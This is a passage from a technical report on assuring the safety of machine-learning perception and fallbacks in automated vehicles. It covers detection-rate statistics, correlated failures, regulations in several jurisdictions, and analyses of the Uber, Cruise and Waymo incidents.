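The tests also have to resemble the situations in which the model misses signs. A flag raised 15 metres before the line counts as a detection, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can no longer stop in time. Low sun can hide the sign and also make the stop line harder to find. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates accidents and requires that the software that decides how to drive fail at least as often after a perception failure as after a correct and timely detection. In some experiments, the assumed failure rate is 100 to 1,000 times higher after a perception failure.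 The same rule is sensible for r, because track tests on a clear day give too high a value if most misses happen in glare.

### The cost of false alarms

This calculation covers only images with a stop sign, so a monitor that flagged every image would have a detection rate of 1 and look perfect, even though the car would brake all the time. The assurance case therefore also needs a target for needless braking.

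Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 derives such a target for automatic emergency braking. In the standard's example, the system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers in a country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and cause 200,000 such collisions, the limit is one needless braking every 3 million kilometres. This limit is strict in one respect, because most needless braking does not lead to a collision. A fallback that only slows the car gently could justify a higher limit, but the team would have to show how often gentle braking leads to harm.

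### Which out-of-scope detectors count

A monitor can also detect that the car has left its ODD. If it detects a share g of these cases, the last term of the formula shrinks from o to o(1 − g). Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the car is abroad, and that a simple satellite position check detects 99% of those. g is then 0.495, which raises the acceptable miss rate from 0.0021 to 0.0025 if the car handles every warning. If it handles only 90% of warnings of both kinds, the acceptable rate is about 0.0024.

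They leave out learned detectors, which compare new images with the training data. To measure a detection rate, a team needs a representative sample of what the monitor is supposed to detect. The test images provide one for missed signs in Germany, but no such sample exists for everything outside the ODD, because it would have to include sign designs that nobody has drawn yet. The team can measure how often a learned detector raises false alarms and can compare two detectors on the same set of unusual images, but neither result gives a value for g.

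Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence. The car may benefit from a detector even though the team cannot subtract anything from the calculated risk for it.

### Why totals hide gaps

The calculation so far uses one miss rate and one detection rate for all missed signs. Suppose a team splits the misses into three failure modes and finds the following (the figures are illustrative, and "handled" means both detected and successfully responded to):

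| Failure mode | Miss rate | Share handled | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in low sun | 0.001 | 95% | 0.00005 |
| Dirty or faded sign | 0.0005 | 90% | 0.00005 |
| Sign held by a crossing guard | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.0001 |
| All three | 0.0016 | 87.5% | 0.0002 |

The car handles 87.5% of all misses, but none of those involving signs held by crossing guards. This failure mode is the rarest, yet it makes up half of the remaining risk. Raising the share of misses handled in low sun from 95% to 99% would reduce the risk by 0.00004, while a fallback that handled half of the crossing-guard misses would reduce it by 0.00005.

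The total also depends on where the car drives. If it moves to an area with many schools and meets five times as many crossing guards, the overall miss rate rises by a quarter, from 0.0016 to 0.002, but the remaining risk triples to 0.0006. A failure rate measured under one pattern of use does not carry over to another, so Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, tie every failure rate to an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use.

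Real detectors have the same problem. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained a detector on American driving images and measured what share of the people in them it found for each combination of weather and time of day.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
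| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The overall figure of 0.653 is very precise because it rests on almost 25,000 people, but it is badly wrong for fog at dawn or dusk. The estimate for those conditions is also uncertain, because it rests on 22 people, some of whom may appear in the same image. Herd and colleagues suggest either collecting more data for those conditions or not using the detector in them.

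They also combine the separate estimates into a new total, weighting each estimate by how often its situation occurs. The new total is still 0.653, but its uncertainty, on their scale, is about 21 times as large. Pooling all the data hides how little the team knows about rare situations.

Splitting the data by failure mode leaves fewer misses for each estimate. In 100,000 images, the three failure modes in the earlier example would produce about 100, 50 and 10 misses. If the car handles 95 of the 100 misses in low sun, the team can claim with 99.99% confidence only that it handles at least about 82% of such misses. For a mode where it handles 45 out of 50, the bound is about 66%. With these bounds, the remaining risk is about 0.00045 instead of 0.0002. A team that wants separate figures for each mode has to collect more images of the rare ones.

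### A better model gives weaker evidence about the monitor

Suppose the team improves the model until it misses only 20 signs in 100,000 images. The monitor detects 9 of these misses, or 45%, slightly more than the 85 out of 200 it detected before. At 99.99% confidence, however, the team can now claim a detection rate of only about 0.11, down from 0.30.

This weak evidence has little effect on the total risk. Twenty misses support a miss rate of about 0.0004, so even without a monitor the risk would be about 0.0009, less than half the target. The weak evidence matters more if the target is stricter or the assurance case relies on the monitor for one failure mode.

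To find 200 misses again, the team would need a million images. It could instead collect images of signs the model is likely to miss, such as signs against a low sun. That would provide many misses quickly, but the measured detection rate would apply only to signs against a low sun.

### When multiplying probabilities is misleading

The product s × d × r is correct if a team measures each factor under the right condition. The detection rate d has to come from images that the model got wrong, and r from cases that the model got wrong and the monitor flagged. If the team measures the factors under other conditions, it assumes that they are independent.

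This assumption often fails because some conditions make both the predictor and its fallback more likely to fail. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each miss 1 sign in 1,000 in clear weather and 1 in 10 in fog, and 1 sign in 10 is in fog. Each sensor then misses about 1.1% of signs overall. Multiplying these overall rates gives an estimate that both miss the same sign about once in 8,400 signs. But both miss about 1 in 100 of the signs in fog, so the true rate is about once in 1,000 signs, more than eight times the estimate. Fog alone causes this difference, since the sensors don't influence each other in this example.

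Betschinske and colleagues require a team that relies on redundant sensors to either verify by testing that the sensors are independent or account for their dependence in its statistics. One option they mention is the beta-binomial model, in which the sensors' error probability varies, so errors tend to occur together.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the exact size of the error for two redundant parts:

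P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the failures are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. When failures are rare, even a weak correlation can make the covariance larger than the product of the two failure probabilities. If two parts each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million uses. With a correlation of 0.01, both fail about once in a million uses, which is 100 times as often. The paper reports measured correlations between 0.58 and 0.92 in systems of AI agents. These figures do not apply to a car's sensors, but they show that separate components can have most of their failures in common.

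Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible test can establish full independence. To confirm by testing, with even 95% confidence, that two channels fail together at most once in 100 million cases, a team would need about 300 million cases without a joint failure. They accept that diverse components usually make a system more reliable and that a team can justify modest confidence in their independence, but they object to claiming that the probability of joint failure is as low as the product of the channels' separate failure probabilities. In their view, very strong claims require a conventional backup so simple and well verified that it may contain no faults.

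The test images can be dependent too. If the 100,000 images show 2,500 signs in 40 frames each, and the model tends to miss a sign in all of its frames or in none, the team effectively has only 2,500 independent trials. Even with no misses, these trials would show with 99.99% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.0037, which is too weak a bound for the target of 0.002.

Salvi and colleagues make a similar assumption in their assurance case for a detector that may miss a stopped car ahead. They multiply the rate of missed objects (0.23), the rate at which a stopped car is ahead (0.0022) and the probability of a crash (set to 1.0 to be cautious), and get 0.00051. The 0.23 covers missed objects in general, so the result is too low if the detector misses stopped cars more often than other objects, and too high if it misses them less often. Salvi and colleagues leave a safety expert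 to judge whether the margin between the result and the chosen limit is acceptable.

### Why numbers need a written argument

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls the difference between a component's estimated failure rate and its actual failure rate in use an "assurance gap". Statistics can close only part of this gap. A confidence bound accounts for chance variation in the sample of test images, but not for the possibility that the team took them from the wrong streets or overlooked a whole class of conditions. For example, 100,000 images taken in summer may give a precise miss rate that is useless in snow. The team therefore has to argue in writing that the images represent the ODD, and a reviewer has to judge that argument without a formula.

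A September 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how a careful analysis can fail in this way. An electrical fault caused an arc that damaged the machine and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow of helium was far greater than in the worst credible accident considered in an earlier risk analysis. More precise figures for the accidents in that analysis would not have helped, because the real one was worse than any of them.

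Confidence in the argument itself is also difficult to quantify. Some methods assign a probability to each claim in an assurance case and multiply the probabilities. With ten claims that are each 95% certain, confidence in the whole case is about 60%, and with twenty it is about 36%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that a more thorough case can therefore score lower than a careless one, because it makes more claims. The claims may also depend on each other. In the paper's example, the same team and budget may be responsible for detecting new cyberattacks, updating the safety case and taking the AI system offline.

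According to Herd and colleagues, industrial safety cases in practice use numbers for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest. Kläs and colleagues propose two separate branches for a data-driven component. In the first, the team calculates the risk and shows that it meets the target. In the second, the team argues that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even if the component already meets the target. A learned out-of-scope detector can support the second branch but not the first. Under the second branch, the team would also need to add a fallback for signs held by crossing guards, if one is practicable, even though the remaining risk in the earlier example is already well below the 0.002 target.

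## What do standards and laws require?

Rules for safety-critical AI often require a fallback, but fewer require evidence that the fallback handles a particular failure mode. If a law only requires that a driverless car can stop when its software fails, the manufacturer can comply by showing that the car stops on command, without showing that the software would detect that it had missed a pedestrian and trigger the stop.

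The rules also differ in legal force. A standard from a body such as ISO is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, though a court may treat it as a measure of good practice. Guidance describes what a regulator expects, and an applicant can usually meet the expectation in another way.

### The UN rules for driverless cars

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for two texts. They have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

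Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than one-fifth of them object. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. GTR 26 binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law. NHTSA says each signatory should start this process and must explain in writing any decision not to adopt it.

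Both texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, a co-chair of the negotiations said in March, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft GTR, on which the American industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) commented, has manufacturers set out claims, arguments and evidence and obtain an independent review. In June, negotiators proposed an amendment concerning the description of how the system responds to failures, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The response can be a fallback, redundant or diverse systems, or the removal of some automated functions.

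What the rules require depends largely on what counts as a failure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, draft guidance on the rules interprets "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" as any failure in the system's capability to drive within its operational design domain (ODD). On this reading, a model's inability to recognise pedestrians in glare would arguably count, even though no part of the car is broken.

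If a car relies on a user to take over, it must check that the user is ready. If nobody responds, it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. The rules specify when a car must do this, but not how or exactly where it should end up. Under the draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and how it gets there depends on the situation and the car's remaining capabilities.

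This flexibility makes sense, but it leaves a gap in the reporting rules. Manufacturers have to report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. According to a paper from the engineering society SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they do not have to report a car that reaches one in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A regulator could therefore see no reported failures for a fallback that regularly leaves cars in dangerous places.

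Nor have negotiators settled how authorities will check every requirement. In a British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), officials identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. Other papers from the same session propose changes that would affect fallbacks:

- Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want a car to go straight to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a person to take over. They also want the car to check that the person is physically in a position to operate the controls.
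- Britain suggests considering new requirements for how a car behaves when it expects remote support and does not get it, which is what would happen to most of a fleet in a citywide power cut.
- Japan wants to examine systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Such a model may have no separate "pedestrian detected" output, so engineers would have to list failure modes and attach monitors in another way.

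The EU has binding rules for fully automated vehicles. Their recitals, published on EUR-Lex, call for criteria to assess whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks.

### Fixed responses in China and Texas

China specifies the fallback in more detail. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car whose user fails to take over must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop in its own lane. It must also switch on its hazard lights and let the user intervene, and it must not resume automated driving until someone restarts the vehicle.

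A tester can check each of these actions on a track. Passing would show that the car can carry out the manoeuvre, but not that it starts the manoeuvre when a prediction is wrong, which requires separate evidence about the monitor.

Texas has taken a lighter approach. Under Senate Bill 2807, a company that wants to run driverless cars commercially must state in writing that each car can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system can no longer perform the driving task. The company does not have to submit a list of failure modes or a safety case. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that, after robotaxis blocked first responders, the state introduced regulations under this law that require licences, emergency-response plans and stronger oversight.

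The emergency-response plan covers how a fire crew can contact the company and move a stopped car that is blocking its engine. A general duty to stop does not address this hazard, which the fallback itself can create even when the car stops as intended. The plan addresses the hazard only after it has occurred.

### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, comes closer to requiring developers to link failures to responses. It requires a safety case in which the developer identifies hazards and faults, mitigates the risks and supports the argument with evidence. It has long lists of things to consider, and a developer may have to justify leaving out an applicable item. An independent assessor reviews the case but can work for the same company. UL 4600 does not set a maximum acceptable risk or prescribe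 a particular fallback.

ISO 21448:2022 requires manufacturers to look for weaknesses in the intended function and the conditions that trigger them. If the resulting risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it, for example by improving a sensor, narrowing the ODD or handing control to the driver. They then test the car in known hazardous scenarios and gather evidence that unknown ones are rare enough. A fallback is one of the permitted measures, but manufacturers must show that the remaining risk is acceptable whichever measure they choose.

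ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components in cars. It covers training data, safety analysis, measures during operation such as monitors, and an assurance argument for the component. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary ISO document that lets an industry use agreed rules before a full standard is ready.

None of the three standards is binding in itself, but they can still matter in practice because manufacturers use them to organise their evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants regulators to accept compliance with established standards, including ISO 21448, as meeting the corresponding parts of GTR 26.

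### Advice for other industries

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions of any kind, such as a camera that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. It is a technical report, so it contains advice and no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, those standards plus extra measures can cover the second, and no known set of measures is sufficient for the third.

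The report describes several architectures for systems that need extra measures. A monitor can switch from the AI to a conventional backup, or a supervisor can keep the AI's commands within safe limits, much as in the Simplex architecture. Engineers can choose among these designs, but the report does not require them to show which failure mode each one addresses.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should turn much of this advice into requirements. Its three parts, still drafts in 2025, cover requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it too would be voluntary unless a law or contract referred to it.

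### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. This issue covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. Applicants have to assess how the AI could contribute to failures, define its operational design domain (ODD) and monitor whether the system stays inside it.

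EASA treats the fallback as a way to deal with the risk that remains after the applicant has completed the other work. If the applicant decides that this risk is unacceptable, they add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that disables the AI and hands over to a traditional backup. An applicant with strong enough evidence about the model may therefore not need a separate fallback.

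In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness. The proposal builds on the concept paper and contains detailed specifications and ways to comply with them. It does not bind applicants, but it indicates what EASA is likely to ask for. An aircraft that contains AI must also meet the existing safety rules, which require manufacturers to analyse failure conditions and show that the most severe ones are extremely improbable.

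### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
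- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay arose partly because companies needed standards and guidelines to put the legal requirements into practice.

Three articles are directly relevant to failures and fallbacks. Article 9 requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take targeted measures against them, and test the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. But one hazard can have many failure modes, and Article 9 does not require a separate argument for each.

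Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness against faults can come from redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

Human oversight is therefore compulsory, but an automatic backup is optional. For many products, the evidence supports the opposite priority, because people overseeing a system lose attention when failures are rare. Article 14 does not itself require a provider to measure how many wrong predictions people catch, so a provider could install a stop button that nobody presses in time, unless its tests under Article 9 reveal the problem. The provider would also have to define a safe state, which is hard for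 a device such as a ventilator.

These articles do not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. EASA's rulemaking is part of this process.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to requiring evidence for each failure, although it does not use the language of fallbacks. Since February 2026, its binding quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to manage risk throughout development. The FDA also recognises ISO 14971, the usual method for doing so. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer takes five steps:

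1. List the hazards and the sequences of events that could turn them into hazardous situations.
2. Estimate the risk of each situation.
3. Reduce the unacceptable risks, preferably by changing the design, otherwise with protective measures or, as a last resort, with warnings.
4. Verify that each measure is in place and that it works.
5. Check whether the measures create new hazards.

For an insulin pump that pauses when its readings look implausible, step 4 requires evidence that the pause prevents an overdose, and step 5 requires checking what happens if the pause lasts all night.

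The FDA has recommended a safety assurance case for infusion pumps since 2014. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices for a risk assessment and a description of how they will manage performance after release. Neither recommendation is binding, but the FDA reviews a submission for most higher-risk devices before sale and can ask for missing evidence.

### The rules compared

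In the table, "measure" means any way of reducing a risk, including a fallback.

| Instrument | Binding in December 2026? | Must failure modes be listed? | Must each have a named fallback? | Must its effectiveness be shown? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | No | Yes, as hazards and faults | No, but risks need measures | Yes, in the safety case | Independent assessor, possibly in-house |
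| ISO 21448 | No | Yes, as weaknesses and triggering conditions | No, but unacceptable risks need measures | Yes, with tests | Mainly the manufacturer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Yes, for the AI component | No, but unacceptable risks need measures | Yes, in the assurance argument | Mainly the manufacturer |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet | Yes, as failure situations | No, one general fallback plus a description of responses | Yes, in the safety case | Independent reviewer and approval authority |
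| Texas rules | Yes | No | No, one general fallback | No, a written statement is enough | State authorities |
| EASA guidance and proposal | No | Yes, in the safety assessment | No, only if the remaining risk is too high | Yes | EASA |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | In force, but not yet applicable | Foreseeable risks, not every failure mode | No, but people must be able to stop the system | Remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard | Provider, or an outside body for some systems |
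| FDA rules with ISO 14971 | Quality rules yes, guidance no | Yes, as hazardous situations | No, but unacceptable risks need measures | Yes, for each measure | FDA, for devices it reviews |

No instrument in the table requires a separate fallback for every failure mode. Such a requirement would be impractical because a system cannot detect every error during operation. The important difference between the instruments is the evidence they require (fifth column). Under the Texas rules, a company can promise a safe stop without evidence, while a manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 has to verify each measure it relies on.

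A "yes" in that column does not guarantee a complete link, because a manufacturer might group several failure modes into one hazardous situation and test the fallback against only the easiest one. Voluntary methods such as SACE, which requires a separate claim for each hazardous failure, are stricter than the law on this point.

### Goal-based or prescriptive rules?

A goal-based rule sets an outcome, such as freedom from unreasonable risk, and leaves developers to argue that they have achieved it. A prescriptive rule specifies the means. For example, China's rule requires a car to try to reach the roadside and switch on its hazard lights.

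HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British transport ministry, recommends goals over prescriptive approval for low-speed automated vehicles because the technology is changing rapidly and there is no standard method for showing that it is safe. A rule that required a particular second sensor could soon be out of date and could discourage manufacturers from finding a better way to handle the same failure. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

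Goals can be so vague that nobody can tell when a developer has met them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft GTR compares a car with a "competent and careful human driver" without defining that baseline. The draft also requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without indicating how many are enough, which the Alliance considers an endless task. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), a set of voluntary objectives from SASWG, partly addresses the vagueness by requiring users to explain and justify how they interpret words such as "appropriate", though someone still has to judge the explanation.

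In the United States, the main dispute is over who should assess safety cases. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, supports safety cases but warns that without independent evaluation they become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants NHTSA to require outside checks and also to finish enforceable safety standards. The Alliance replies that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the GTR. It would prefer regulators to audit the documents without delaying deployment, and would let suitably separated staff of the manufacturer act as independent reviewers.

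The Alliance may be right about capacity, but that strengthens Consumer Reports' argument. If no authority can assess a safety case properly, the public has little reason to rely on it, whether the authority reads it before or after the cars are on the road. Reviewing it afterwards also exposes people to any failure that the reviewer would have found beforehand.

Prescriptive rules are easier to enforce because a tester can see whether a car changed lanes or switched on its lights. They also set a minimum that applies however persuasive the assurance case is. But they protect only against failures that the rule-makers foresaw, and a fixed response can be wrong for a particular failure. For example, a car that has lost its side cameras should not change lanes to reach the roadside, so China's rule needs an exception for severe failures.

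Regulators can prescribe the form of the assurance argument without prescribing the technology. For example, they could require a separate entry for each hazardous failure mode, with its detector, response, end state and test results, and let the developer choose the detector. For degraded modes, HORIBA MIRA proposes a similar "minimum equipment list" of the subsystems that must be free of faults before a vehicle may operate in a given mode. A reviewer could check such a list against the design, and the vehicle's software could enforce it during a journey.

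Reporting rules can also be prescriptive without restricting the design. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether the car was outside its ODD, whether a relevant system failed, whether the car requested a takeover or began a move to a minimal risk condition, and whether it used remote assistance. It also wants the number of miles driven with the system engaged, because calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the distance travelled.

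## How have fallbacks failed on the road?

Three incidents with self-driving cars left detailed records of how a fallback failed. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, nobody braked for a pedestrian whom the car had detected more than five seconds earlier. In San Francisco in 2023, a car pulled over with an injured woman trapped underneath it. In the same city in 2025, a power cut triggered requests for remote help from many cars at once.

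### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The road was dry and lit, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

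| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, then along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, then along the next lane | None |
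| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert and gradual slowing |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never predicted that she would cross the road. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It could not calculate her movement from a single position, so it treated her as static. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would follow her lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

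The changing labels were a sign of trouble. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the label had changed twice. The car was then 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 67 metres with gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared. A monitor for label changes could have slowed the car at this point, but the software kept the car at about 72 kilometres an hour.

The Uber car recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. The delay made it more likely that braking would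 be too late to prevent a collision, because a car at 70 kilometres an hour covers 19 metres in a second.

Removing the delay alone would not have saved much speed in Tempe. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. If the car had started to brake at 1.2 seconds within that limit, it would have hit the woman at roughly 50 to 55 kilometres an hour instead of 63. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35. (These rough figures ignore the time the brakes themselves need to respond.)

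The fallback for such an emergency was the operator, but the car did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond, so she had to notice the danger herself. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one.

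An assurance case would have needed evidence that Uber's operators would be watching. Uber had cameras pointed at them but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. In autumn 2017 it had also cut the crew from two people to one. The fallback failed at the response stage, because the software left emergency braking to the operator and nobody made sure that the operator was paying attention.

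The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was a second fallback, but Uber's system disabled it because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

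Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with several changes:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- The car brakes in an emergency without the one-second delay, even if it can only soften the impact.
- Volvo's emergency braking stays on. Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system has priority.
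- Two people ride in the car, and a system monitors their attention in real time.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour. It also simulated the crash with newer software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed that error, but little evidence of how the software would handle other unusual movements.

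### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

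| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan suggest a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, 6.6 metres ahead. Braking now would avoid contact |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
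| 0 | It hits her at 30 kilometres an hour and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Up to 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

It dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

After a collision, the car could either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape along the side. The car pulled over because it had misjudged the situation. Carrier Management (2024) reports three errors that Exponent identified: the car did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position on the road.

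The failure occurred between detection and response, when the car correctly detected a collision but passed on the wrong collision type. A track test of the pull-over manoeuvre would not have revealed this fault. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the case as one of functional insufficiencies, the weaknesses that ISO 21448 is meant to uncover.

The car also had no way to discover its mistake before acting on it, because it moved off again only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed permission from its remote staff to move, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian and then lost her. Waiting in the lane for a few seconds carries some risk from other traffic, but that risk is small compared with the risk of moving when someone may be under the car. The woman's lower legs were visible in a side camera throughout,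 so a person looking at that camera's picture could have seen the problem.

Another fallback limited the harm. The trapped woman's body resisted the car's movement, a front wheel began to spin, and the car responded to the slipping wheel by slowing to a stop, without identifying the cause. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. A response that does not depend on the right diagnosis can therefore help when the diagnosis is wrong, but this one took effect late. The car took four seconds to enter the degraded mode and another three to stop.

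Cruise then failed to explain clearly to regulators what had happened. According to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise staff played or tried to play a full video but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, according to Cruise's statement.

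On 7 November, Cruise recalled its driving software. According to the defect description quoted by NHTSA, the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should have remained stationary. The company halted operations, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

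### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote operator to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The times below come from Waymo's answers to a state regulator (Waymo, 2026) and the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

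| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo reports no notable problems for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stationary Waymo car on the way and arrives 40 minutes late |
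| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives most of its reports of stuck cars |

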